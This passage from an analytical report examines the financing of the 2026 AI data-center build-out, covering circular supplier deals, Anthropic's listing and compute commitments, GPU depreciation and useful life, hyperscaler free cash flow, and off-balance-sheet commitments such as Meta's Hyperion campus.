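The European Central Bank (ECB) examined these deals in November. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić warned that circular financing makes it difficult to judge how much real demand there is. Puga and five ECB colleagues gave a fuller account in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (2026). *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the deals inflate the expected revenue of both the chipmaker and the cloud company, and that a company's reported demand is "partly driven by that firm's own financing decisions".

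Suppose outside demand supports $80 billion of chip sales in one year and $88 billion in the next, a rise of 10%. In the second year, the chipmaker also finances $20 billion of purchases by customers who could not otherwise pay, so its total sales rise 35%, to $108 billion. An analyst who expects another 35% rise will forecast $146 billion for the third year. But if outside demand grows another 10%, it will support only $97 billion, and the chipmaker would have to finance the other $49 billion to meet the forecast.

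### Gains and losses on Anthropic's shares

Real companies have reported large gains of the same kind as the 50-cent gain in the example. Lichtenberg reported that the ECB had noted that other income at Alphabet and Amazon came from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic. Amazon's $9.5 billion gain in the third quarter of 2025 came from one such revaluation.

These gains can now reverse much faster because Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They soon fell back to around $100 (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO*).

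A hypothetical 10% stake in Anthropic would be about 1.8 billion shares. Each $10 change in the share price would raise or lower the owner's pre-tax profit by $18 billion, about as much as AWS's third-quarter operating profit. A stake of that size is plausible, since Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own cap.

The same rise in value caused most of Anthropic's reported loss. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and the amount it owed on them rose as the shares became more valuable. Like Amazon's $9.5 billion gain, the charge involved no cash.

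Neither figure is much use for judging whether data centers earn back their cost. The earlier estimates of returns at AWS and Google Cloud used operating profit, which excludes gains on shares but still reflects whatever the labs paid with their suppliers' money. A supplier could also lose on its shares in a lab and its sales to that lab at the same time, since the shares would probably fall just as investors began to doubt that the lab could pay for its computing.

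### A few labs account for much of the backlog

A company's backlog is the money customers have contracted to pay for services it has not yet delivered. In early 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or about $281 billion, according to Oninvest's *"Staggering" $660 billion in AI spending by bigtechs has heightened market anxiety* (2026).

Amazon's backlog is spread more widely, but Anthropic and OpenAI still account for a large part of it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) compares Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon, $110.0 billion, with an AWS backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September. The commitment equals 19% of that backlog. OpenAI had committed more than $100 billion by April, so the two labs together probably account for about a third.

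Anthropic has also promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, which is about equal to Google Cloud's current annual revenue. Anthropic expects to spend a further $125-150 billion on computing with Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031, though Google would be only one of the suppliers.

Oracle's reliance on OpenAI was already hurting its shares in February. Oninvest reported that they fell 18% in five days as investors worried about OpenAI's funding, even though Oracle had just raised $25 billion of debt and expressed "high confidence" that OpenAI could raise money and meet its obligations.

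If a lab can't raise enough money, its supplier still has a legal claim but may not be able to collect. If OpenAI had been able to pay only half of what it promised, Microsoft's February backlog would have shrunk by $141 billion, or 22.5%. If Microsoft had not yet built the capacity, it could have saved some of the cost by building less.

If a customer fails, the supplier has to find another one for the capacity it has already built. In the earlier example, customers pay $40 million a year for servers that cost $30 million a year in operating expenses and depreciation. If the next customer pays only $30 million, the supplier makes no profit on the servers. OpenAI buys from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, so if it failed, all three would be looking for new customers at the same time, which would push prices down further.

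Some of Anthropic's contracts are firmer than others. It must pay the three large cloud companies agreed minimums even if it uses less computing, and it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract, though it can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Its agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, are much looser. From early 2027, either company can end them with 90 days' notice, so the full amount is not guaranteed.

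### How much of the bill do the labs' customers pay?

Comparing a lab's total revenue with its computing bill shows whether it could pay the bill without investors' money, even though nobody can tell whether a particular dollar in its bank account came from a customer or an investor. The table compares the two for Anthropic, in billions of dollars, using figures from Zinner and Sean and the October run rate given earlier.

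| Period | Revenue | Computing bill | Share covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | | about twice revenue | about 50% |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | about 9.0 | about 180% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 172% |
| Next 12 months, at third-quarter revenue | 67.8 | 69.8 | 97% |
| Next 12 months, at the October run rate | 81 | 69.8 | 116% |

The last two rows use the commitments due in the 12 months after September, nearly all for computing. They hold revenue flat, which is pessimistic, and leave out any other computing Anthropic might buy, which is optimistic.

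Excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, Anthropic's staff and other non-computing costs came to about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, or $23 billion a year. Adding that to the $69.8 billion gives $93 billion, about $12 billion more than the October run rate. Anthropic could easily cover that gap from its reserves, but not every year if its commitments kept rising and its revenue didn't.

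Anthropic has hardly needed its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. If Anthropic were paying its suppliers mainly with money they had invested in it, it would have far less left.

OpenAI is in a weaker position. If computing made up 56% of its $21 billion in third-quarter costs, the same share as at Anthropic, its computing bill was $11.8 billion, and its $10 billion of revenue covered 85% of that. If computing made up 70%, revenue covered 68%. These are rough estimates, but in both, revenue from customers covered most of the computing bill, and investors funded the rest of it along with all other costs.

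### The case that the demand is real

Suppliers commonly lend to their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and equipment makers lent to telecom companies in the 1990s. A loan can simply bring forward a purchase that the customer can afford over time. The danger is that the customer never earns enough to repay the loan, so the labs' own sales matter more than whether their suppliers have invested in them.

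Anthropic's sales are large and spread over many customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and about 250 spent more than $10 million. Net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Some of the revenue comes from the suppliers Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which buy Anthropic's models for their own use or to put in their products. But when Microsoft charges an office for a product that uses one of those models, the money ultimately comes from an outside customer.

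Computing power is also scarce enough that Anthropic pays extra to get it quickly. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, about half of its computing bill, and told investors that it paid "significantly more" for this than for capacity under its long contracts. A lab that bought computing only to please its investors would have little reason to pay that premium. The shortage also protects the suppliers, who could probably rent out a failed customer's servers today without much of a discount.

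That protection may not last as long as the contracts, some of which run into the 2030s. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to pay for its computing while its own customers can leave at any time. Price competition has already begun to reduce its revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, but the cuts would hurt much more if growth slowed.

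### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic raised far more from the public than from its suppliers when it listed. Anthropic (2026) reported that it received about $91.6 billion from the share offering and another $26.0 billion from shares sold privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. The suppliers therefore provided 22% of the $117.6 billion raised, before fees. Their money would pay for about eight months of Anthropic's computing at the third-quarter rate.

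In a circular deal, a supplier can hide a discount by overpaying for a lab's shares in return for a large order, which makes the supplier's sales look better than they are. Here the suppliers paid $83 a share, the same as the public, and other investors were soon willing to pay over $100. The suppliers also gained no formal control, since their class of shares has no votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

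The new money makes Anthropic's contracts considerably safer for the next few years. Including that money, its September reserves and an unused credit line, Anthropic had about $264 billion available, or 3.8 times the commitments due within 12 months. That total would cover 58% of the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030, even if customers paid nothing.

But most of this cash came from shareholders, so it doesn't show that customers will pay enough over the life of the data centers. Future fundraising will also depend on a public share price. Kelvin Wong, an analyst at the trading firm OANDA, told Xinhua that a lasting fall in Anthropic's shares could lead investors to reconsider what other AI companies are worth. That could make fundraising harder for OpenAI, which needs the money more.

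### Nvidia becomes more selective

Nvidia has put more than $100 billion into companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave through stakes and other financial support, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达临时CEO：未来投资AI供应链将更“审慎”和“严谨*. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a smaller company that rents out AI computing power and often relies on borrowed money. Nvidia's announced $100 billion agreement with OpenAI never materialized, Oninvest reported in February.

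Reuters' *‘Business as usual’* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, promised in November to be "disciplined in how we commit capital". Nvidia will now support customers with weak credit ratings, including neoclouds and all private companies, only after they find users for the chips. The change may have started before Kress took over. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Jensen Huang had already begun to pull back, after Nvidia backed a record 129 venture deals.

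Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in the latest reported quarter, but the most it could owe on financial guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Nvidia pays on a guarantee only if the customer fails to pay. This backing lets the customer borrow from a bank that might otherwise refuse, so the bank supplies the cash while Nvidia bears much of the risk.

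If the two kinds of support don't overlap, their total rose by about 4%, while Nvidia's revenue rose by 20%. That suggests new support did not cause most of the quarter's growth, although guarantees from earlier quarters may have helped buyers pay for some of the chips.

Kress's rule should prevent neoclouds from filling data centers with chips that nobody has agreed to use. It does less to reduce demand's dependence on Nvidia's own money, because a neocloud could meet the condition by signing a contract with OpenAI, which Nvidia also funds. In the same quarter, Nvidia raised its commitments for supplies and production capacity from $279 billion to $390 billion in preparation for selling many more chips. If it supports fewer financially weak customers, it will need more buyers who can pay without its help.

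## How long will the equipment keep its value?

Even if the AI labs pay every bill, the equipment bought in 2026 may not earn back its cost, because better chips could undercut it first. AI chips usually keep working for six years or more, but what customers will pay for them in the fourth, fifth and sixth years is much less certain.

The earlier payback calculation assumed that $700 billion of equipment would last six years. The table shows the same calculation for shorter lifespans, still with running costs of $70 billion a year and a 10% cost of capital. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

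| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Revenue required in the first year | Yearly revenue required to maintain the same capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 233 | 373 | 2,100 |
| 4 years | 175 | 315 | 1,733 |
| 6 years | 117 | 257 | 1,365 |

Cutting the equipment's life from six years to three doubles annual depreciation and raises the first-year requirement by 45%. The last column assumes that the companies keep $4.2 trillion of equipment in use, or six years of spending at $700 billion a year. If the equipment lasted only three years, they would have to spend $1.4 trillion a year to maintain that stock.

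### Chips age faster than buildings

Only part of the $700 billion will buy assets that lose value as quickly as chips. At Microsoft, short-lived assets made up about three-quarters of capex in the latest quarter. If the same share applied to the whole $700 billion, $525 billion would go to chips and servers and $175 billion to buildings and power connections. Assuming the buildings last 25 years, the first-year requirement is $235 billion if the chips last six years, $278 billion if they last four and $322 billion if they last three. The buildings' long life lowers the requirement, but cutting the chips' life from six years to three still adds about $88 billion.

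Three-quarters is probably too high for the group. Part of Microsoft's recent rise may come from its new 25-year life for buildings, which keeps more of its leases out of capex. Amazon (2026) reports that its servers and networking equipment had cost $172 billion by the end of 2025, and its land and buildings $155 billion. The equipment total grew by $59 billion that year and the land and buildings total by $32 billion, but the buildings include warehouses.

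A company that rents a data center may get little of the building's lasting value. The rating agency Moody's found in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that US data center leases used to run 10-15 years and that AI is leading to shorter, renewable leases that match the life of the computing equipment. But to win over landlords, hyperscalers often make a significant further commitment that they don't record as debt. Even with a short lease, they may therefore bear part of the risk that nobody wants the building afterwards.

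### The lives the companies assume

Hyperscalers commonly used to assume that servers would last three or four years and now assume five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In their latest annual reports, Alphabet uses six years for most servers and network equipment, Amazon five to six, and Microsoft (2026) two to six. Meta uses 5.5 years for most servers, according to the research firm Hudson Labs. Cooper adds that Oracle has also lengthened the lives it assumes for its servers.

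Amazon and Meta most recently changed their estimates of server life in opposite directions. Amazon lengthened its estimate from five years to six in January 2024, then returned to five for some equipment a year later. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the reversal to faster technological change, particularly in AI, and report that it added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it decided to retire early. Meta lengthened its estimate from five years to 5.5 in January 2025, which cut its depreciation for the year by $2.9 billion and raised its net income by $2.6 billion.

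The newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet points out that Meta started from a lower figure than Amazon, so these opposite moves brought the two companies' estimates closer together. This weakens the case of critics who have cited the moves as proof that managers pick whatever useful life suits them.

### Michael Burry's accusation

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the companies in November 2025 of overstating their profits by overestimating how long their equipment would stay useful. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, inflating profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. He thought it made no sense to lengthen the assumed lives of computers while Nvidia was bringing out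 better chips every two to three years.

Even more profit is now at stake because the companies' spending has grown so much. If the $525 billion of chips and servers in the example lasted three years but the companies assumed six, they would understate depreciation on that single year's purchases by about $260 billion over the three years.

Meta did not respond to Fortune's questions, and Oracle declined to comment. The accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) reports in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, rejected the criticism at a conference in November 2026, arguing that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

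Cooper, who writes about company accounts for investors, doesn't think long useful lives for servers are evidence of misreporting. Two companies can reasonably plan to keep the same server for different periods. If one expects to sell a $100 server for $40 after three years, it should depreciate only $60, or $20 a year. If the other keeps the server for six years and then scraps it, it charges about $17 a year, so its annual profit is only about $3 higher even though it keeps the server twice as long.

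Cooper also argues that managers have a reason to be realistic about how long equipment will last, because a mistake eventually shows up in the accounts. Suppose a company depreciates $100 million of servers over six years, then realizes after two years that they will last only four. It has charged about $33 million and must charge the other $67 million over the next two years, so the yearly charge doubles to about $33 million. This risk discourages optimistic estimates, but only weakly while a company is growing fast, because the correction applies to old servers that are a small part of the total.

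Cooper is more concerned about US accounting rules, which, unlike international rules, don't require companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately. Suppose $60 of a $100 installation goes to chips that last three years, and $40 to cooling and power equipment that lasts ten. The average life, weighted by cost, is 5.8 years, so depreciating the whole installation over six years seems fair. But depreciating the parts separately would result in charges of $24 a year for the first three years, compared with $17 under a single six-year life. A company can therefore report early profits that are too high even if it makes every estimate honestly.

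The useful life a company assigns to its servers doesn't change how much cash they bring in. Rajgopal therefore treats whether the accounts are right and whether the investment earns enough as separate questions. Even if Burry is wrong about fraud, the data centers could still be a poor investment.

### Most chips don't wear out

Published failure rates are low. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, examined records for GPUs (graphics processing units), the main type of AI chip. A widely quoted 9% yearly failure rate is based on interruptions to Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Faulty GPUs and their memory stopped the training unexpectedly 220 times in 54 days, or about nine times a year for every 100 chips. A restart fixes most memory errors, so the 9% figure overstates how often chips fail permanently.

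Staff at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois had to replace only 0.36% of A100 chips and 0.82% of the newer H100s a year. At the H100 rate, about 5% of the chips would fail in six years. That rate is based on two replacements in 146 days, so the true rate could be several times higher. Even at 3% a year, more than 80% of the chips would survive six years.

Cloud companies also keep old chips for a long time. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after launch by Zeoli's count, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. None of the chips had stopped working. But a company that buys a chip two years after launch and retires it with the rest of its generation at year eight gets only six years of use from it. A long stay in the catalog also doesn't show how many of the chips still had customers, or what those customers paid.

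### An old chip can work and still lose its value

Suppose a chip rents for $4 an hour when it is new. A later chip does three times as much work and rents for $6 an hour, so customers can get an hour of the old chip's work for $2. The owner of the old chip can now charge at most $2 an hour. If electricity and upkeep cost 50 cents an hour, the owner will keep it running, but will earn at most $1.50 an hour after those costs, down from $3.50.

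Whether $1.50 is enough depends on how much the owner earned before the drop. Suppose $100 million of servers bring in $30 million a year after running costs under a three-year contract. For the owner to earn 10% a year before tax over six years, the servers must bring in at least $13.6 million a year for the next three years, or 45% of the original amount. The old chip in the example keeps 43%, so it falls just short. If the servers earned nothing after the first contract, that contract would have to bring in $40 million a year.

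Rental and resale prices would be the best test, but there is little public evidence on them. Few companies sell used AI chips, and the loan agreements of the neoclouds CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale bar routine sales of their GPU servers, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). CoreWeave's lenders agreed to six-year depreciation, so they apparently find that period reasonable, but they made no allowance for resale value afterwards.

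Cape Fear Advisors also compared three cloud companies' list prices for successive generations of chips. The price fell in only one of nine steps from one generation to the next, so the companies could charge less for an older chip and still find customers. But large customers rarely pay list prices, and a comparison between generations doesn't show how far the rent on a single chip fell as it aged.

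Jensen Huang was blunter about Nvidia's own H100 generation, known as Hopper. *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes him as saying that once its successor, Blackwell, was shipping, "You couldn't give Hoppers away". Huang was trying to sell Blackwell chips, and older hardware has fared better in the 2026 market than he suggested. In the third quarter, Anthropic was paying significantly more for short-term computing than under its long contracts. In a shortage that severe, owners of older chips can probably charge good prices too, but that will be harder when supply catches up.

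Companies can also move old chips to lighter work. Microsoft researchers tested this kind of sorting in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026). When they sent short, medium and long requests to separate groups of machines during one peak hour of real traffic, they needed about half as many GPUs as before. This supports Nadella's point about software, although the study did not test old chips in particular. The same software also makes new chips more productive, so old chips may not become any more competitive with them.

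Meta has a different reason to keep its old chips. It uses them to choose posts and ads, which can make them worth more to Meta than to any buyer. Rajgopal argues that a low resale price would therefore be a poor measure of their value to Meta, though outsiders then have to rely on Meta's own judgment.

### High early profits can mislead

Zeoli thinks the chips physically last seven to nine years, longer than the companies assume, but earn most of their money early. The companies charge the same depreciation every year. Suppose $100 million of servers bring in $38 million after running costs in the first year, and a quarter less each year after that. Depreciation over six years is $16.7 million a year.

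| Year | Cash after running costs ($ million) | Profit after depreciation ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 21.3 |
| 2 | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 16.0 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 12.0 | −4.6 |
| 6 | 9.0 | −7.7 |

The first-year profit is 21% of the purchase price, but at a 10% cost of capital, the six years of cash flow are worth only $98 million, slightly less than the servers cost. The investment falls short even though the company was right that the servers would last six years.

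This weakens the optimists' best evidence. The estimated returns of 15-17% at AWS and 26% at Google Cloud are based on profits from the first year or so, when most of the new equipment was at its most valuable. A company that keeps growing quickly always has mostly new equipment, so its average profit can stay high for years before the lower profits from older equipment become visible.

### Chips that wait for electricity

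A chip in a warehouse loses value without earning anything. Amazon set up a process called Early Rack Receipt to take delivery of Nvidia racks before the data centers for them were ready. It expected to receive about $5 billion of racks this way, plus roughly $3 billion each month. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) attributes these figures to internal emails from August that Business Insider obtained. Amazon said that storing hardware near its sites was best practice.

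If the racks lose earning power as quickly as the servers in the table, a six-month wait costs about 19% of their purchase price in lost cash, or nearly $1 billion on $5 billion of racks. Amazon hasn't disclosed how long the racks wait, and $5 billion is only about 2% of its planned capex for 2026. Customers' eagerness for the capacity Amazon installs is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't reduce the loss on racks still waiting to be installed.

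Companies start depreciating equipment only once it is ready for use, as Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* explain, so the cost of waiting doesn't show up in profits. The delays could get worse. According to Sterling, Morgan Stanley expects US data centers to face a 32-gigawatt power shortfall through 2028, about a third of what they need.

A power shortage can also shorten the life of chips already in use. Suppose an old rack earns $1 million a year after running costs. A new rack using the same electricity would earn $2.5 million and cost $1.2 million a year in depreciation and return on capital, leaving $1.3 million. A company with spare power would run both, but one without it would do better to replace the old rack, even though that rack still makes money. A chip shortage, by contrast, makes old hardware more valuable.

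### When cheaper AI raises revenue

The price of AI output has fallen very fast. *AI Capex Arms Race* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of capability falls 50-fold in a typical year. The post's own comparison, over a longer period, shows a slower decline. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $20 per million tokens at its 2020 launch, and by early 2026 a comparable model cost $0.07, roughly a 280-fold drop in five years, or about threefold a year. Customers also tend to move to better, more expensive models, so the average price they pay falls more slowly.

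Lower prices raise total revenue only if use grows more than enough to offset them. Suppose customers buy 1,000 units of AI output at $10 each, and each chip produces 100 units. Ten chips meet that demand and earn $1,000 each. The table shows what happens if the price halves to $5.

| Units sold | Total revenue | Chips needed at 100 units each | Chips needed at 200 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | $8,000 | 16 | 8 |
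| 2,000 | $10,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 3,000 | $15,000 | 30 | 15 |

When the price halves, total revenue falls if use grows by 60%, stays the same if use doubles, and rises by half if use triples. After a 90% price cut, use would have to grow tenfold to keep revenue level.

Total revenue can rise while the owner earns less from each chip. If the price per unit falls from $10 to $5 and each chip still produces 100 units, each chip earns $500 instead of $1,000, even when total revenue has risen to $15,000. If better software doubles each chip's output, every chip in use still earns $1,000, but if customers buy only 1,600 units, two of the original ten chips stand idle.

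The reason prices fall therefore matters. Software that gets more work out of installed chips can protect their owners, whereas better new chips lower the price without raising the output of the old ones. St. Amant and colleagues similarly argue that costs have to fall at least as fast as prices to keep the same return on capital, and much of the cost is the hardware. A company can't lower what it has already paid for a chip, so it has to get more work out of it.

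The nearly sevenfold rise in Fortune 500 companies' spending on Amazon's Bedrock suggests that use has so far grown more than enough to offset lower prices. Better models probably caused much of that growth, so it doesn't show that price cuts alone would raise revenue. Customers on long fixed-price contracts keep paying the old price until they renew, so a drop in what old chips can earn may take several years to show up in the hyperscalers' accounts.

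## Who is paying, and what do the companies owe?

By the autumn of 2026, Amazon and Alphabet were spending more on the AI build-out than their operations brought in. Lenders, landlords and new shareholders supplied the rest, as Greg Jensen had predicted the previous December. The source of the money determines who loses if the equipment earns too little. A company that paid cash for its servers has made a poor investment, but one that borrowed may also be unable to repay its lenders.

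### Did free cash flow turn negative?

In February InvestorPlace expected the hyperscalers to cover the early losses from their own cash. That month analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI set out two warning signs that this was failing, both based on the companies' combined free cash flow forecast for the next 12 months (Edwards, 2026, *Big Tech approaches 'red flag' moment*). The forecast had already fallen below its 2022 low, which Evercore called a "yellow flag". A negative forecast would be a "red flag".

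Free cash flow has fallen a long way since then at the companies with recent figures:

| Company | Period | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | 11.2 |
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | −42.4 |
| Alphabet | April to June 2026 | −5.9 |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 2025 | 43.6 |
| Microsoft | October to December 2025 | 5.9 |
| Oracle | 12 months to November 2025 | −13.2 |

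Amazon's deficit averages about $10.6 billion a quarter. Together with Alphabet's $9.1 billion, that is nearly $20 billion, so Microsoft and Meta would need a combined quarterly surplus larger than that to keep the four companies' total above zero. Microsoft and Meta have both raised their spending since the periods in the table. The midpoint of Meta's 2026 spending plan, $135 billion, is 17% more than the cash its operations produced in 2025.

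Evercore's measure is forward-looking, and the outlook is worse. Alphabet's operations generated about $42 billion in cash in the third quarter, or $169 billion at an annual rate. Gerut reported that its capex could reach $300 billion in 2027. At that level, Alphabet would be about $80 billion short even if its operating cash grew by 30%. If Amazon's deficit matched its latest one, Microsoft and Meta would together need more than $120 billion of free cash flow to offset the two shortfalls. Evercore's red-flag condition has therefore very probably been met, although this is a rough estimate and not Evercore's own conclusion.

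The February claim was too optimistic, but the tech analyst Luke Lango overstated the change when he wrote in October that Alphabet was now funding the build-out "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Alphabet's operating cash still covered 82% of its $51.4 billion of capex that quarter. Lango also called it a "how do we pay for it" problem rather than a lack of demand, which fits the doubling of Google Cloud's revenue. Negative free cash flow means that a company needs outside money, but as the earlier server example showed, it doesn't indicate whether the servers will earn back their cost.

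### Where the outside money comes from

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, described in January how AI was pushing large technology companies to rely less on operating cash and more on debt. The companies can raise money in several ways, which differ in who takes the risk and what appears in the accounts.

| Source | Who supplies the money | Does the hyperscaler record a debt? |
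|---|---|---|
| Fewer buybacks, or new shares | Shareholders | No |
| Bonds | Bond investors | Yes, immediately |
| Leases | A landlord, who often borrows against the promised rent | Only when the building or equipment is ready for use |
| Private credit | Funds and insurers that lend directly, on terms they rarely publish | Only if the hyperscaler is the borrower |
| Joint ventures | An outside owner and its lenders | Usually not, if the hyperscaler doesn't control the venture |

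Cutting buybacks frees only the cash a company was going to pay out. Alphabet has also sold new shares, raising $84.8 billion in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. That would cover more than two years of deficits at the third-quarter rate, but only about one year of the $80 billion shortfall estimated above. This is the safest kind of outside money for the company because it never has to be repaid, but existing shareholders now own a smaller part of any future profit.

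The hyperscalers have borrowed mainly by selling bonds. They sold more than $100 billion worth in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Alphabet alone raised more than $30 billion in one week in February 2026.

Leases, private credit and joint ventures often overlap. A developer might borrow from a private credit fund to build a data center that a hyperscaler has promised to rent. The lender relies on the hyperscaler's rent, but the developer owes the money. Insurance Journal (2026) named Meta among the companies that have made such arrangements popular, and quoted BIS economists who said the arrangements strengthen the links between hyperscalers and investors outside the banking system.

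### Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center

Hyperion, a data center campus that Meta is building in Louisiana, shows how a company can use a building without recording the debt that pays for it. A joint venture owns the campus. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% of the venture, and Meta holds 20%.

Beignet Investor, not Meta, borrowed the money. Beignet, which holds Blue Owl's stake in the venture, sold about $27 billion of bonds. The bonds were rated A+ and yielded 6.58%, Lichtenberg reported. Interest at that rate is about $1.8 billion a year, which Meta's rent is supposed to cover.

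Meta described its two main promises when it announced the deal in October 2025. It agreed to lease the campus for an initial four years, with options to extend. It also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up part of the loss if the property is worth less than an agreed amount when Meta leaves. The guarantee is capped and covers the first 16 years of operation.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Meta leaves after four years, when the guaranteed value is $24 billion and the campus is worth only $14 billion to anyone else. Meta then owes the venture $10 billion, if the cap allows it. If Meta stays, it keeps paying rent. Meta can't easily avoid the cost by leaving, which is why investors would accept bonds from a company with no business other than Hyperion.

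Three accounting rules keep most of this off Meta's balance sheet:

- A company adds a venture's debts to its own only if it controls the venture, and Meta treats this one as outside its control.
- Under US rules, a lease does not appear as a liability until the tenant can use the asset. Even then, Meta would count only the first four years of rent unless it was reasonably certain to renew.
- A guarantee does not appear at its maximum amount. Meta would record a large liability only if a large payment became probable.

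The lease rule can make a large difference. At a 5% interest rate and a rent of $2.5 billion a year, four years of rent would be worth about $9 billion today, and 20 years would be worth $31 billion. A company that expects to stay for 20 years but signs for four therefore shows less than a third of what it will probably pay.

Meta probably pays for this flexibility through the rent, since each percentage point that the venture pays above Meta's own borrowing rate adds $270 million of interest a year. In return, Meta reports less debt and limits its losses if it no longer needs the campus.

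### How much the companies have promised

Central banks and rating agencies have tried to add up such promises across the industry. The Federal Reserve (Fed), the US central bank, included a section on data center debt in its November financial stability report for the first time. According to Lichtenberg's (2026) account of the report, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not begun and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments. The other commitments were residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for an agreed minimum even if it uses less.

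The day after that article, Lichtenberg reported that the European Central Bank had counted more than $4 trillion at eight companies. Moody's had counted about $2.8 trillion at five companies in September, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026).

| Who counted | Companies | Commitments outside recorded debt |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | about $2.8 trillion |
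| Federal Reserve | The same five, plus Nvidia and Broadcom | more than $3 trillion |
| European Central Bank | The same seven, plus Anthropic | more than $4 trillion |

Anthropic, which has promised to spend $900.9 billion, may account for most of the gap between the two central banks' totals. Nvidia could account for much of the gap between Moody's total and the Fed's, because the company's supply commitments alone were $279 billion before it raised them to $390 billion. But the totals have different dates and methods, so they can't simply be subtracted from one another.

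Adding more companies to the total also counts some of the same spending more than once. Suppose Anthropic promises Amazon $10 billion for computing power. To supply it, Amazon signs $3 billion of leases and orders $4 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $1 billion of parts. These commitments total $18 billion, but Anthropic needs only $10 billion from its customers and investors to pay for them all. The larger total still helps show how many companies would be in trouble if Anthropic failed to pay.

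The seven companies in the Fed's count also had more than $800 billion of recorded debt by the middle of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Fed governor Michael Barr instead said the total would pass $800 billion by the end of the year. He said the commitments had grown faster than the debt, EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reported.

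The Fed also measured borrowing by everyone involved in advanced computing, not just the seven. This wider group issued more than $680 billion of debt in 2026 up to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Its share of investment-grade bonds sold by companies outside finance rose from less than 6% to about 31%. Total outstanding public debt for this purpose was more than $1.1 trillion, and private loans would add an unknown amount.

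Large US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to the sector, including technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and electricity utilities. A loan to Microsoft counts the same as a loan to an untested developer, and the total is not an estimate of how much the banks could lose. The Fed judged the banking system to be sound.

### Why commitments are not the same as debt

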